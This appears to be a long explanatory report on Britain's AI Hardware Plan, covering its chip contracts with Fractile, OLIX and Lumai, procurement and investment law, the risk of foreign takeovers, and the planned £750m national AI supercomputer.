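The chip purchase differs most from the vaccine scheme in who can earn the money. The three chip contracts use up almost all of the £150m, so a fourth company that makes a better chip in 2027 can't claim a share, whereas the Serum Institute could still join the vaccine scheme a decade after it started.

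The government has a practical reason to choose suppliers early. Engineers have to plan a supercomputer's power, cooling and software, and they can't do that for whichever chip later passes a test. Vaccine donors, by contrast, could add a manufacturer without rebuilding anything. They too signed supply contracts with particular companies, but only after those companies had qualified.

Britain's purchases of Covid vaccines are a better comparison. They were also the government's model for the scheme, according to *UK government will buy tech to boost AI sector* (Smyth and Heikkilä, 2025). In 2020 the government ordered vaccines from several named companies before their trials had finished. It spread the orders across different technologies because it didn't know which would work, and some contracts included payments it couldn't recover if a vaccine failed. The chip contracts follow a similar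 pattern. Fractile relies on stacked memory, OLIX on fast memory spread across many chips, and Lumai on calculating with light, so one technical problem is unlikely to stop all three.

This can be a good way to buy an uncertain technology, but it requires officials to judge which companies are likely to succeed. The vaccine scheme largely avoided that judgement by paying whoever met the standard.

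### The £250m still to come

The remaining £250m of the £400m is for more specialised hardware in the supercomputer's second phase, which DSIT planned to switch on in 2029/30. In its July notice, DSIT said that phase would add more inference hardware. The government says it will spend the money "as the most promising technologies mature", so it should be able to test finished products before buying them, which makes this closer to ordinary procurement.

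The £250m may still influence what companies do now. Start-ups that missed out in December have a reason to keep developing their chips, and Fractile, OLIX and Lumai have a reason to deliver on time. But the government has published no specification or price and has not promised to buy from every company that qualifies. A start-up can therefore describe the £250m to investors as an opportunity, but not as a guaranteed order.

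Ministers could turn part of this money into a true advance market commitment by publishing a test and a price well before 2029. They may be able to run the test on the AIRR Foundry, a specialist supercomputer at Durham University where British companies can demonstrate their hardware on real AI work. The Cabinet Office announced £9.8m for the Foundry in December. If the government used it to choose suppliers, it might have to admit foreign companies as well.

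### Can the government insist on buying British?

Ministers were clearer about buying British in November 2025 and December 2026 than in between. Lumai's *UK Government backing marks a pivotal moment for next-generation AI hardware* (2025) quotes the original aim of being a "first customer for promising UK startups". In June 2026 the government said only that British firms were "well placed to compete", and made them no guarantee. By December the Cabinet Office was listing the contracts under the heading "Buying British".

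The June press release confused people by saying the £150m would buy chips from "innovative startups and British firms". RCR Wireless' *UK pumps money into sovereign AI* (2026) pointed out that these could be separate or overlapping groups. Capacity's *UK government commits £400m to AI chip purchases in sovereign compute push* (2026) reported that the government would buy directly from UK-based companies, but Raconteur more accurately noted that the plan didn't require this.

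Procurement law may explain the caution. Under the Procurement Act 2023, a department normally has to advertise a contract of this size and judge bids by published criteria. The Act also protects suppliers based in countries that have procurement agreements with Britain. The most important of these agreements is the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Government Procurement, whose members include the United States, the European Union, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Where that agreement applies, a department can't reject Nvidia or Cerebras for being American, and it can't make local content or investment a condition of the contract.

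A department can still design a competition that suits British start-ups. It can ask for a new type of inference chip instead of a GPU, and divide the order into parts small enough for a young company to supply. It can also give some weight to wider benefits such as skills training, as long as foreign bidders are scored on the same terms. A large American company could still win, but it would have less of an advantage than in a single order for a whole supercomputer.

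A department can award a contract without a competition in some circumstances, such as when it buys prototypes or other new goods that a supplier develops at the department's request. The chips do not fit this exception well because all three companies were already developing products for the wider market. The WTO agreement's version of the exception also excludes large-scale production meant to establish that a product is commercially viable or to recover research costs, and the purpose of this scheme is almost entirely to help products become commercially viable.

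Departments can also exempt a contract from the Act on national security grounds, but nothing public shows that the government did so for the chips. It could have chosen the three British winners through an open competition, a direct award or an exempt process. If the Act's ordinary rules apply, the government must publish contracts of this size within about three months of signing them, although it can redact commercially sensitive details. The published contracts could answer many of the questions about tests and payments.

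The government has been more explicit about eligibility in a separate Sovereign AI scheme worth up to £100m, which is easy to confuse with the chip scheme because that also started at £100m. Only start-ups and smaller companies registered in the UK can compete for the separate scheme's contracts to supply new AI products. Even this rule doesn't guarantee British ownership, since a foreign parent company can register a British subsidiary.

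### Would the money do more elsewhere?

The order is small for the companies that ministers most often praise. Kendall admitted that the original £100m "sounds small", Smyth and Heikkilä reported. The Council for Science and Technology estimates that designing and manufacturing one leading-edge chip costs about £110m to £150m, so the order shared by the three companies would cover roughly the cost of one chip.

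Fractile had also just raised more than £500m at a valuation above £5bn, according to EconoTimes' *UK Public Funds Back Fractile in AI Chip Round Above £500 Million* (2026). An equal share of the contracts would be about £49m, less than a tenth of the amount raised. Fractile looks like the company in the example that would have built its chip anyway. Investors may have expected the government's order when they agreed to the deal, but the order is unlikely to have decided whether the chip went ahead.

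Supporters think having the government as a customer matters more than the amount it spends. Joost Verbek of Oriole Networks, which wasn't among the three winners, told Raconteur that the important change was the government "becoming a customer as well as an investor". A working installation in a national supercomputer would give a start-up evidence to show cloud companies, whose orders could be many times larger. That would only work if the hardware performed well and other buyers trusted the results, and independent, published measurements would do much more to build that trust than a ministerial announcement.

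The government's investments make its choice of suppliers harder to defend. Its Sovereign AI Fund took part in an OLIX funding round announced in August 2026, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. On 11 November, the Cabinet Office announced that the fund and the British Business Bank were investing in Fractile (*Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm*, 2026). Less than four weeks later, the government named both companies as suppliers. A contract can increase the value of the state's shares, and officials may be reluctant to reject a late or disappointing chip from a company the state partly owns.

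None of this shows the choice was unfair. Private investors had already put far more money into Fractile and OLIX, so officials were not the only ones who thought the companies were promising. Lumai also won a contract, and the government did not mention any existing investment in that company. A strict performance test would protect taxpayers from a bad choice, but the public can't judge how strict the test is until the government publishes it.

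Researchers face a more practical risk, because a new chip may arrive with unreliable software or lack functions their models need. The £146.8m is about a fifth of the supercomputer's budget. Isambard-AI cost £225m, and at that price the same money would buy roughly 3,500 more of its Nvidia superchips, with the supporting equipment. Prices have changed since, but researchers are still giving up a substantial amount of dependable computing power for the chance of better chips.

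DSIT planned for some of these difficulties. It kept part of the budget for established hardware, so researchers should still have ordinary AI chips if the new ones disappoint. It also asked organisations that wanted to host the machine how they would install, test and operate the new hardware, and what experience they had solving technical problems with suppliers. A good host could keep unfinished systems for specialist testers and open them to other researchers once they were reliable. The companies could then still demonstrate their chips, while researchers with deadlines used the GPUs.

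## Will the purchases and investments keep chip firms in Britain?

The orders and investments may help keep chip engineers in Britain for the next few years, but they give ministers little power to stop a foreign company from buying Fractile or OLIX. The two companies raised about £1.1bn between them in 2026, mostly from private investors, so neither depends on the state. The government has announced no condition requiring either to stay.

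### Sold abroad or listed abroad

When Kendall launched the Sovereign AI Fund in April 2026, she promised founders they would "never have to choose between your ambition and your home" (UK government, *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*). Several of Britain's best-known technology companies already had foreign owners.

Demis Hassabis and his co-founders sold DeepMind, their London AI laboratory, to Google in 2014 for a reported £400m. Hassabis insisted that it keep its headquarters in Britain. Gavin Haynes, writing in UnHerd (2026), credits that condition with anchoring the cluster of technology companies around King's Cross.

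SoftBank bought Arm in 2016 for £24.3bn. It made legally binding promises to keep Arm's headquarters in Britain and double its UK workforce within five years. The promises had expired by the time Arm returned to the stock market in 2023, when it chose New York over London.

SoftBank also bought Graphcore, in 2024, without disclosing the price. Press reports put it at about $600m, less than the roughly $700m that investors had given the company. Graphcore had struggled to win customers from Nvidia, and its revenue in 2022 was only $2.7m. In 2023 it urged ministers to reserve part of a planned public supercomputer for British chips, but the government's next big AI machine, Isambard-AI, used Nvidia chips.

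In 2025 the American company Qualcomm paid $2.4bn for Alphawave, which designs circuits that move data between chips. Journalists usually count the sale as a British loss, although Alphawave's founders started the company in Toronto and later listed it in London.

A company can have a foreign owner and still do much of its work in Britain, as DeepMind does. It can also list abroad without moving its staff. Nscale, a British company that builds AI data centres, chose New York for its £35bn stock market listing in September 2026 but promised to keep Britain central to its expansion (Koopman, 2026, *Nscale vows stay in UK despite £35bn US stock market listing*).

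Google bought DeepMind because its research was going well, while Graphcore needed a buyer because too few customers wanted its chips. A large government order might have kept Graphcore independent for longer, but it would have done little to persuade DeepMind's shareholders to turn down Google.

### Are chip companies thinking of leaving?

The day before London Tech Week, the Telegraph reported that ministers planned to buy chips from British companies to encourage them to stay in Britain. *UK to buy AI chips from British tech firms, Telegraph reports* (Smith) says the newspaper had seen draft proposals. *UK plans to buy AI chips from British firms* (Stan, 2026) covered the same story under a headline about stopping them "leaving for the US". Its examples were companies that had already been taken over by foreign buyers or listed abroad, not start-ups planning a move. There appears to be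 no public report that Fractile, OLIX or Lumai has considered moving to America.

In the hardware plan, the government expressed a more general concern that Britain would not get the full benefit of its inventions if the most promising companies could not grow, "remain headquartered in the UK" or sell their technology around the world.

The United States has a strong pull on British chip firms, partly because many of their customers are there. University of Sussex's *Experts warn UK semiconductor firms are at risk from global trade war* reports that 51% of the industry's customers are based in the US. The share could be higher for AI chips in data centres, because the biggest buyers are American. Haynes cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet will spend a combined $5.3 trillion over five years. Fractile was reportedly in talks with Anthropic in mid-2026. A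 start-up with a customer like that may want engineers nearby to install the chips and fix problems, even if it designs them in Bristol.

Chip firms have less reason than they used to have to leave Britain to raise money. *UK announces new £1.1bn bet on AI infrastructure* (Nugent, 2026) reports that European start-ups working on AI computing, hardware and data centres raised €4.3bn in 2025, up from €1.6bn the year before. However, much of the money for the largest deals comes from American investors, who may prefer the company to be nearby.

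Staff are the other common reason firms leave. EMEA Finance's *The UK government bets big on AI* says fewer than half of Britain's top AI academics stay in the country, and that many founders leave for the US once their companies reach a certain size. Both claims are about AI in general, and chip designers may be less mobile, since they work in large teams and Bristol already has a workforce with decades of experience.

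### What the government offers

The Sovereign AI Fund normally invests £1m to £10m in a young company alongside private investors, according to Sovereign AI's *Our mission*. Boardwave (2026), a network for leaders of software companies, reported a cap of £20m. The fund is meant to make money for the taxpayer. Its chair, the venture capitalist James Wise, said companies "must have the potential to be a huge commercial success" (Tech.eu, *Sovereign AI moving at speed “Craig David would blush at”*, 2026).

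The fund can also give a start-up up to a million GPU hours on public supercomputers, equivalent to about 114 GPUs running nonstop for a year. The computing time is most useful to companies that train AI models. A chip designer can use it to study how models behave, but usually needs design software and access to a foundry more.

Visas probably matter more to chip companies. Companies that receive investment get visa decisions within one working day and ten free visas for research staff. Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment* describes a further scheme that refunds the cost of bringing researchers and engineers to Britain, including the health surcharge, which can add thousands of pounds per person. The fund will also pay the legal fees of a foreign start-up that wants to become a British company, according to *Britain's Sovereign AI Bet* by the law firm Travers Smith.

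The British Business Bank typically invests in venture funds, whose managers choose the companies. It can also invest in a company directly, as it did with Fractile.

The bank may put £150m into the new fund led by Playground Global, which would be its biggest commitment to any fund. Playground is opening a UK office, its first outside America, and its partners include Pat Gelsinger, the former chief executive of Intel. His contacts could help a British start-up find a manufacturer or a large customer, and that help might be worth as much to it as the money.

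But it's unclear whether the Playground fund exists yet. The bank hadn't finished its deal in June, and nobody appears to have announced since then that the fund has closed, meaning that investors have committed their money. On 8 December the Cabinet Office listed what the government had delivered in the plan's first six months. The list included Fractile, OLIX, Callosum and Tendrils as companies with public investment, but not the Playground fund.

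### Who owns Fractile and OLIX?

OLIX announced its latest funding round in the summer of 2026. It raised $312m at a valuation of $3.3bn (about £2.5bn), according to IBTimes UK's *School Dropout's AI Startup Hits $3.3B Valuation in Nine Years* (2026). The article valued the stake of OLIX's 25-year-old founder, James Dacombe, at £946m, which would be about 38% of the company. The government announced that Sovereign AI took part in the round but did not disclose how much it invested.

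Fractile's round in November was more than twice as large. EconoTimes reported that Goodwin, its founder, said it had raised $720m in a round led by Thrive Capital, Lightspeed, Redpoint and Founders Fund. The Cabinet Office also named CapitalG, an investment fund owned by Google's parent company. All five are American. Sovereign AI and the British Business Bank both invested too, again without disclosing how much. The government valued Fractile at more than £5bn. A person involved in the deal told Reuters the valuation was $7bn, which is about the same.

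If the £20m cap still applied, Sovereign AI could have bought at most 0.8% of OLIX and 0.4% of Fractile in these rounds. The bank may own more of Fractile. A shareholder with less than 1% can't normally block a sale, though any investor can ask for special rights as a condition of investing. Dacombe's decision would matter far more to OLIX's future than the government's.

### What would stop a company from leaving?

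The Cabinet Office describes the start-ups that Sovereign AI supports as "firmly anchored in the UK". A start-up fits that description if its founders, leadership, operating headquarters or a large part of its staff are in Britain. A chip company could therefore move its headquarters to California and still qualify if enough engineers stayed in London. Odyssey, one of the first start-ups to receive free supercomputer time, already has operations in California as well as a team in Britain.

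In return for the computing time, the fund gained a right of first refusal on later investments in some of the companies. This gives it a chance to invest before others do, but not a veto over where those companies move.

When Sovereign AI launched, the law firm Bristows pointed out in *State capital meets supercomputing* that national investment funds in other countries often ask companies to keep their research at home. Bristows thought it was not yet clear what terms the British fund would seek. When the government announced its investments in OLIX and Fractile, it mentioned no commitment on headquarters or jobs, no limit on selling intellectual property and no golden share. The investment agreements are private and could contain such terms.

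The fund has good reason not to demand much, because it competes with private investors and promises in *Backing British AI Startups* to match their terms. A founder with several offers would probably turn down an investor who wanted control over where the company is based. The state can ask for more from a young company with few other options, but that company might then find it harder to raise private money later, because investors pay less for shares they may be unable to sell freely.

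The government's strongest power to keep chip firms in Britain comes from the National Security and Investment Act 2021. A buyer must notify the government before taking more than 25% of a company in certain sensitive fields, including AI and computing hardware. Ministers can block the deal, attach conditions to it or reverse it after completion. They can also review the sale of assets such as chip designs.

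They can use these powers only to protect national security, however, not to keep jobs or profits in the country. In the chip industry they have mainly acted against buyers with Chinese links. In 2022 they ordered Nexperia, a Dutch company with a Chinese owner, to sell most of the Newport factory that once belonged to Inmos. In 2024 they ordered the Chinese-backed owner of Future Technology Devices International, a Glasgow chip company, to sell its 80% stake. They let SoftBank buy Graphcore, Qualcomm buy Alphawave, and Vishay, another American company, take over the Newport factory.

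| If a chip company wanted to... | Could ministers stop it? |
|---|---|
| Sell itself to a foreign company | Yes, but only on national security grounds |
| List its shares in New York | Not normally |
| Put a new American parent company above the British one | Possibly, because this can count as a change of control, but again only on national security grounds |
| Sell or license its designs abroad | Sometimes, on national security grounds or through export controls |
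| Hire most of its new engineers abroad | Only if it had agreed to a limit in a contract or investment deal |

The chip orders could make ministers more willing to intervene in a foreign takeover. If Fractile's hardware ends up in the national supercomputer and the AI Security Institute relies on it, ministers could more easily treat a foreign takeover of the company as a security risk. Blocking an American buyer on those grounds would still be a big step, especially while Britain depends on the United States for most of its AI.

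### Would they have stayed anyway?

Fractile and OLIX have together raised almost $1.5bn (about £1.1bn) in 2026, including the $220m that each raised earlier in the year. That is about the size of the AI Hardware Plan. The government's £146.8m of orders, which the two firms share with Lumai, equals 13% of the money they raised.

An order has an advantage over an investment of the same size, because the company doesn't have to give up any shares. But the company has to spend part of the money making the hardware, and what is left is unlikely to decide where a company worth billions of pounds puts its headquarters.

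Fractile and OLIX also had roots in Britain before the government placed its orders. Fractile was already expanding in London and Bristol in May, and OLIX has offices in both cities. Joséphine Kant of Sovereign AI said Dacombe was proud of where he came from, and noted that he named his holding company Bletchley Industries, presumably after the wartime codebreaking centre. The name doesn't commit him to staying in Britain, but there is a better reason to expect both companies to stay for now. They plan to deliver their first chips in 2027, and moving a design team before then could cause an expensive delay.

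Keeping the firms in Britain will be harder once their chips are finished. If the chips work well, an American cloud company or AI developer could offer to buy the firm that made them, as Google did with DeepMind. If they sell badly, the firm could run short of money and need a rescuer, as Graphcore did. The government's order offers some protection against weak sales because it guarantees at least one customer if the hardware meets the agreed terms. However, a successful installation may also attract bidders and make a takeover more likely.

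The order probably matters most to Lumai. It announced a funding round of just over $10m in 2025, so even a contract worth far less than an equal share of the order could change what it can afford. Lumai is also the company with which ministers had the best chance of negotiating commitments to stay in Britain.

The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade expects its support to create more than 450 jobs in the UK, along with apprenticeships and graduate schemes. The contracts are worth about £326,000 for each of 450 jobs, although the government also gets the hardware for its money. The department did not say in its announcement whether the companies had to create those jobs to be paid. Even if a company is sold, its engineers could stay in the area, as happened with Inmos.

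### Should Britain mind if they are sold?

A sale to a foreign company can help later start-ups by giving founders and early employees money to invest and experience to reuse. Bristol's chip founders did this on the way from Element 14 to Graphcore. DeepMind has had a similar effect, as its former senior staff founded Cursive, an AI company that now gets free supercomputer time from the British government. If ministers had blocked Google's purchase in 2014, DeepMind might have stayed independent, but it might also have had far less money for research and trained fewer people.

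Haynes doubts that Britain could have kept Arm. He argues that no British company was big enough to buy it in 2016, and that any future British technology giants would leave for the same reasons. Public stakes of a few million pounds do not help create a British buyer of that size. However, Arm might have stayed independent without SoftBank, because it was profitable and already listed in London. Its shareholders sold because SoftBank offered 43% more than the market price.

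Before the government published its 2023 semiconductor strategy, the Centre for European Reform argued that the strategy should recognise that successful chip companies are globally focused. A British designer is likely to need American design software, an Asian factory and customers on several continents. If ministers made it too hard to sell a company or raise money abroad, some founders would start their companies in the United States.

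The hardware plan partly accepts this argument. It aims to anchor more AI hardware work in Britain "from both UK and internationally headquartered firms". By that standard, Graphcore is still a success as long as its engineers work in Bristol. It is much less of one for anyone who wants British control, because SoftBank decides what Graphcore makes and who can buy it.

These two aims could also conflict within the Sovereign AI Fund. Suppose it owned 0.4% of Fractile and an American company bought Fractile for £25bn. The fund would receive £100m, a very good return on £20m, but the government would lose one of the few British suppliers it was trying to build up. A fund that has to make money for taxpayers would find it hard to vote against such an offer, even if its vote could change the outcome.

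Playground's investors would face the same temptation, and their only duty to British taxpayers would come from the terms they agree with the bank. The government says the fund will invest in UK-based companies, but it has not said what happens if one of them moves after taking the money. Playground's closest contacts are in Silicon Valley, so the companies it backs may find their first big customers, and perhaps their eventual buyers, there. This would make little difference to Fractile, whose main backers are already American. It could matter more to a company with ten employees that has not yet decided where to do most of its hiring.

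## What will the £750m supercomputer be, and when will it work?

The supercomputer will combine a core of ordinary AI chips with groups of specialised inference chips. The first phase is due in early 2028 and the full service between April 2029 and March 2030. The published budget could buy about two to three times as many chips as Isambard-AI has. As of 8 December 2026, little more than a year before the first phase is due, the government does not appear to have named a site.

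### Several kinds of chip in one machine

DSIT's call for host organisations, which opened on 17 July 2026 according to BTW Media, gives the fullest description of the supercomputer. It covers what DSIT "currently" had in mind, so the design could change.

An established company such as Nvidia or AMD would supply the supercomputer's core, which DSIT calls the "spine". The core would do general AI work, including training, which most inference chips do badly or not at all. Several modules of inference chips would sit alongside it, starting with hardware from Fractile, OLIX and Lumai. The core and the modules would share storage and a fast network.

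The AI Research Resource already has chips from three suppliers, but in separate machines: Nvidia in Isambard-AI, Intel in Dawn and AMD in Zenith. Researchers write their programs for the machine they are using. In the new supercomputer, a layer of software would coordinate the different chips, though DSIT has not explained how.

The simplest method is to send each job to one kind of chip. A training run would go to the core, and a long list of questions for a finished model would go to an inference module. Splitting one job between several kinds of chip is much harder. For example, an AI agent that searches scientific papers for possible drugs could use one chip to read the papers, another to write out its reasoning, and a CPU to run the chemistry programs it needs. Software such as Callosum's is meant to manage such splits. If it can't do so fast enough, researchers could still use all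 the hardware through the simple method.

DSIT also allowed for a quantum module, which the government wants to add "over time" but has not committed any money to. Quantum computers use the physics of very small things, such as single atoms, and could do certain calculations, like simulating some molecules, that would take ordinary computers far too long.

### Why "2030" is too simple

In June the UK government said the machine would be among the world's most advanced "when deployed in 2030". DSIT's timetable in July was more precise:

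| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Early 2028 | Financial year 2029/30 |
| Electrical power | Up to 10 megawatts (MW) | 20 to 30 MW in total |
| What it adds | Early capacity and the first new inference chips | More inference modules and the full service |
| Budget for specialised chips | £150m | £250m |

The financial year runs from April 2029 to March 2030, so the full service could start well before 2030. The two official dates agree only if it starts between January and March 2030.

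The other £350m is for the established hardware, the data centre and related infrastructure. Running costs may be extra. At an assumed price of 20p per kilowatt-hour, electricity for a machine using 20 to 30 MW around the clock would cost £35m to £53m a year. DSIT asked potential hosts what they pay for electricity and how exposed they are to price rises.

### The search for a host

Organisations had until 10 August 2026 to tell DSIT they were interested. This call for interest was not yet a competition and did not commit the government to anything. DSIT planned to study the replies, question some respondents and possibly invite a shortlist to apply. A minister would make the final decision. No shortlist appears to have been announced since. On 8 December the Cabinet Office said only that the government was "advancing" its commitment to the machine.

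The host, or the leader of a group of hosts, must be a British research organisation that has run large national computing services. A commercial data centre company could therefore join a bid but not lead one. The universities of Bristol and Cambridge have that experience because they run the current machines. DSIT also said it would consider how public computing is spread around the country. This could help a region that has no large machine, but such a region is less likely to have an organisation with the required experience.

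Edinburgh has the experience too, but would need much more electricity. EPCC, the university's supercomputing centre, has a 30 megavolt-ampere supply, enough for about 30 MW. It is extending a computer room so that its own new supercomputer can use up to that amount (EPCC, 2026).

Edinburgh's project also shows how tight the timetable is. EPCC installed the power supply there in 2020. Builders began the main work in early 2026, and EPCC expects to open the service in early 2028, so building and installation should take about two years even with the power already in place. A host chosen in early 2027 would have about one year to get the first phase of the AI machine running.

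It could still be possible, especially if the host already has a suitable building and 10 MW to spare. London Economics, a consultancy that evaluated the AI Research Resource for the government, called the speed of setting up Dawn and Isambard-AI "remarkable", according to *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026).

A host that needs a new grid connection would be a much bigger risk, and it would compete with commercial developers for power. Electric Insights' *AI and data centres push up Britain's electricity demand* reports a forecast that electricity demand from British data centres will quadruple by 2030. DSIT asked hosts to list power they expected to get but did not yet have full consent for. It could then choose a site with 10 MW available now and more expected later, but a delay to the remaining power would hold up the full service.

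### How big could it be?

DSIT has not said how many chips the supercomputer will have, but its budget and power supply each limit the number. Isambard-AI cost £225m, or about £41,000 for each of its roughly 5,448 superchips. The table applies that price to the new machine, followed by a higher price of £60,000 for newer chips. The higher price and both power figures are assumptions, and include each chip's share of the networking, cooling and other equipment.

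| | Chips £750m could buy | Chips 20 to 30 MW could run | Tighter limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips like Isambard-AI's, at £41,000 and 1 kilowatt each | About 18,000 | 20,000 to 30,000 | Money |
| Newer chips, at £60,000 and 2 kilowatts each | 12,500 | 10,000 to 15,000 | Money above 25 MW, power below it |

Nebius's £1.7bn pledge offers a rough check. The company plans to use the money to bring its UK capacity to 65 MW by 2027, according to the University of Bristol. That is at least £26m per megawatt, and more if some of the 65 MW already existed. At that price, £750m would pay for at most 29 MW, so the budget is probably a slightly tighter limit than the site's power. A site with much more than 30 MW would leave room for later expansion but would not make this machine bigger without a larger budget.

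These estimates give a machine with 10,000 to 18,000 chips, compared with Isambard-AI's 5,448. The difference in computing power could be larger, because newer chips are faster. If each new chip were three times as fast as one of Isambard-AI's, 12,500 of them would have about seven times Isambard-AI's computing power.

However, the estimates assume the whole budget is for GPUs, and £400m of it is for specialised chips whose prices are not public. The remaining £350m would buy about 5,800 newer GPUs at £60,000 each, roughly as many chips as Isambard-AI has. The actual number would probably be lower, because the £350m also has to pay for space, power and cooling for the specialised chips. Researchers who depend on ordinary GPUs may therefore gain much less than they would expect from a £750m budget.

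The supercomputer will be small by commercial standards. Nebius alone plans to have more than twice the supercomputer's maximum power in the UK about two years before the full service opens. American companies are building single sites of a gigawatt (1,000 MW) or more. A one-gigawatt site could run 500,000 of the newer chips in the table, 40 times as many as the £750m could buy.

### Edinburgh's other £750m supercomputer

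Edinburgh's Next National Supercomputing Service will have a similar amount of power to the AI machine, with 24 MW for the computer itself. EPCC expects it to use large numbers of GPUs and to open in the first quarter of 2028, around the same time as the AI machine's first phase. The two machines differ mainly in the work they will do and the arithmetic that work requires.

A weather simulation moves forward in small steps, each starting from the result of the one before, so tiny rounding errors can build up until the forecast is wrong. To limit this, scientists often store each number in 64 bits. A language model usually works with far less precise numbers, so engineers often store its weights in 8 bits or fewer, which saves memory and electricity. Many inference chips get their speed by leaving out fast 64-bit arithmetic, so a climate scientist would have little use for them.

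Researchers will use the Edinburgh machine to work on problems such as extreme weather, aircraft design and blood flow in the heart, according to EPCC's *AI Minister marks milestone on supercomputer build* (2026). EPCC's *Next National Supercomputing Service* also lists AI among the machine's purposes, so a researcher who wants to combine a physical simulation with an AI model might prefer Edinburgh.

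The Edinburgh project also has a clearer route to completion. Builders had finished the frame of its extension by September 2026. The competition to supply the computer began in July, and EPCC expects to announce the winner in early 2027. The AI project has suppliers for some of its most experimental chips but no publicly named building to house them.

### Who will get time on it?

The government will decide who can use the supercomputer, even though another organisation will host it. DSIT said it would allocate time under the AI Research Resource's existing policy. The government's access rules require projects to take place in the UK and aim to benefit it. Giving a company free computing time can also count as a subsidy, so the government has to follow subsidy law.

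The current schemes suggest how this might work. The table combines details from the government, UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* and the OECD. The last two rows come from a 2026 UKRI call and a UK government call for scientific projects.

| Scheme | Who or what it is for | GPU hours per project | Time to use them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Newcomers and researchers testing their code | Up to 10,000 | 3 months |
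| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized UK companies | Up to 20,000 | 3 months |
| Innovator | Larger research partnerships | 50,000 to 150,000 | 6 months |
| 2026 call for Isambard-AI | Larger projects | 50,000 to 1.4 million | 6 or 12 months |
| AI for Science | Research in priority areas | 200,000 or 1 million | Set by each call |

A Gateway project gets the equivalent of fewer than five GPUs running nonstop for three months. The largest award in the table equals 160 GPUs running nonstop for a year, about 3% of Isambard-AI's maximum capacity of 48 million GPU hours a year.

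Universities have been the heaviest users so far. Salmon reports that 43 of them ran 414 projects during the period London Economics studied. There was enough capacity then, but the evaluators saw early signs of a shortage as companies supported by Sovereign AI received more time. The government has since promised to double the computing time for firms backed by the Sovereign AI Fund. Applicants to Sovereign AI requested 67 million GPU hours in three months, more than Isambard-AI can provide in a year. A new machine with 12,500 GPUs could add about 110 million hours a year, but universities and start-ups would still have to compete for them.

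Even that is tiny next to the demand forecast by the consultancy Technopolis, which estimates that Britain uses 33 to 40 billion GPU hours a year and will need 1.1 trillion by 2031, according to Salmon. Technopolis also estimates that national facilities meet about 15% of current demand, which would be at least 5 billion hours, or 100 times what Isambard-AI can supply. The two estimates almost certainly measure different things. Demand is probably growing fast, but the forecast is a poor guide to how large a public supercomputer should be.

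The AI Security Institute is likely to be another user. In the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's announcement of the chip contracts, Fractile's founder, Walter Goodwin, named the institute among the public bodies that would benefit. It has already used Isambard-AI to study data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in a model's training data. It could use fast inference chips to run thousands of safety tests on a model, if it had a copy.

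DSIT's call reserves no share of the machine for the institute or for companies backed by the Sovereign AI Fund. The government may also need new rules for a machine designed around inference. A GPU hour is a poor unit for allocating time on chips that aren't GPUs, and an hour on Lumai's optical processor may be worth much more or less than an hour on OLIX's chip. Rapid Access also covers only products that have not yet launched. Under that rule, a start-up could test a chatbot on the supercomputer but would have to move it elsewhere before serving customers.

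### What could go wrong?

Software may cause the most trouble in everyday use, because engineers have to adapt each model to each kind of chip. Supporting ten popular models on a GPU and three unfamiliar chips would mean maintaining 40 combinations, and developers constantly release new models. Engineers also have to check the answers, because chips round numbers differently. The same model may not give exactly the same results on each chip, which can matter a lot to a scientist trying to repeat an experiment.

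Even with good software, the machine could have the wrong mix of chips. Suppose inference modules provide 60% of its computing power, but only 30% of the work researchers run on it is inference. Half of the inference capacity would stand idle while people queued for GPUs. An all-GPU machine would be less efficient at some tasks, but it could switch between training and inference as demand changed. DSIT can reduce this risk by watching how people use phase 1 before choosing the mix for phase 2.

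Late chips would be a more immediate problem, because Fractile's and OLIX's delivery plans leave little slack before early 2028. DSIT wants phase 1 to bring additional capacity as well as the novel chips. If the additional capacity includes some of the established core, the supercomputer could open without waiting for a late supplier's chips. Otherwise, one or two start-ups could delay the whole first phase.

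The host also has to prepare the building before it knows exactly what will go inside. Different chips can need different racks, electrical connections and cooling. At Edinburgh, cooling and electrical equipment takes up about 70% of the building around the new computer room, so late changes there would be slow and expensive. A host can leave spare space and connections, but that leaves less money for chips.

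DSIT was willing to consider hosts that would not have the required security certificates until December 2028, months after the first phase is due to open. Some early users might therefore have to do sensitive work, such as research with patient records, on another machine.

The hardware will also age quickly. Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th in a world ranking of supercomputers in the year to November 2026, and Dawn fell from 92nd to 117th. The ranking tests precise scientific arithmetic, so it isn't a good measure of AI performance, but AI chips also fall behind as faster ones appear. By the time the full service opens in 2029/30, two and a half to three and a half years will have passed since the government chose its first inference chips. It can still spend the £250m for phase 2 on newer designs, provided it doesn't choose those too early as well.

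## How does the plan fit Britain's record of compute promises?

Britain built the AI supercomputers it funded in 2023, about a year later than it first promised. Its larger plans have gone less well. Ministers announced a supercomputer for Edinburgh in 2023, shelved it in 2024 and revived it in 2025, and it should open in early 2028. Public AI computing power has at most doubled since ministers promised to multiply it by twenty. Two of the best-known private projects have also run into trouble.

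### The promises of 2023

In March 2023 an independent review of Britain's computing needs recommended an exascale supercomputer and a separate pool of computers for AI. An exascale machine can do a billion billion precise calculations a second. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government backed both ideas in that month's Budget and promised about £900m.

The promises grew over the autumn. In September ministers chose Bristol to host Isambard-AI, and in October they chose Edinburgh for the exascale machine, with installation due to start in 2025. In November they raised the budget for the first phase of the AI Research Resource (AIRR) to £300m and said Isambard-AI and Cambridge's Dawn would be running from summer 2024. Later that month the Chancellor promised another £500m for AI computing.

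### Labour shelves £1.3bn

Labour won the general election in July 2024. Within a month it had shelved £800m for the Edinburgh machine and the extra £500m for the AIRR. Isambard-AI and Dawn went ahead.

Labour ministers said the Conservatives had announced the £1.3bn without putting it in any budget. The Conservatives disputed this, and Salmon describes "protracted arguments" between the two parties over whether the Edinburgh money had been allocated. Whoever was right, a public announcement and a named host did not protect the project. The University of Edinburgh had reportedly already spent £31m on housing the machine.

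Five months later, Labour adopted a more ambitious goal for AI. The AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025, which the technology investor Matt Clifford wrote for the government, recommended expanding the AIRR's capacity at least twentyfold by 2030, and ministers accepted the recommendation.

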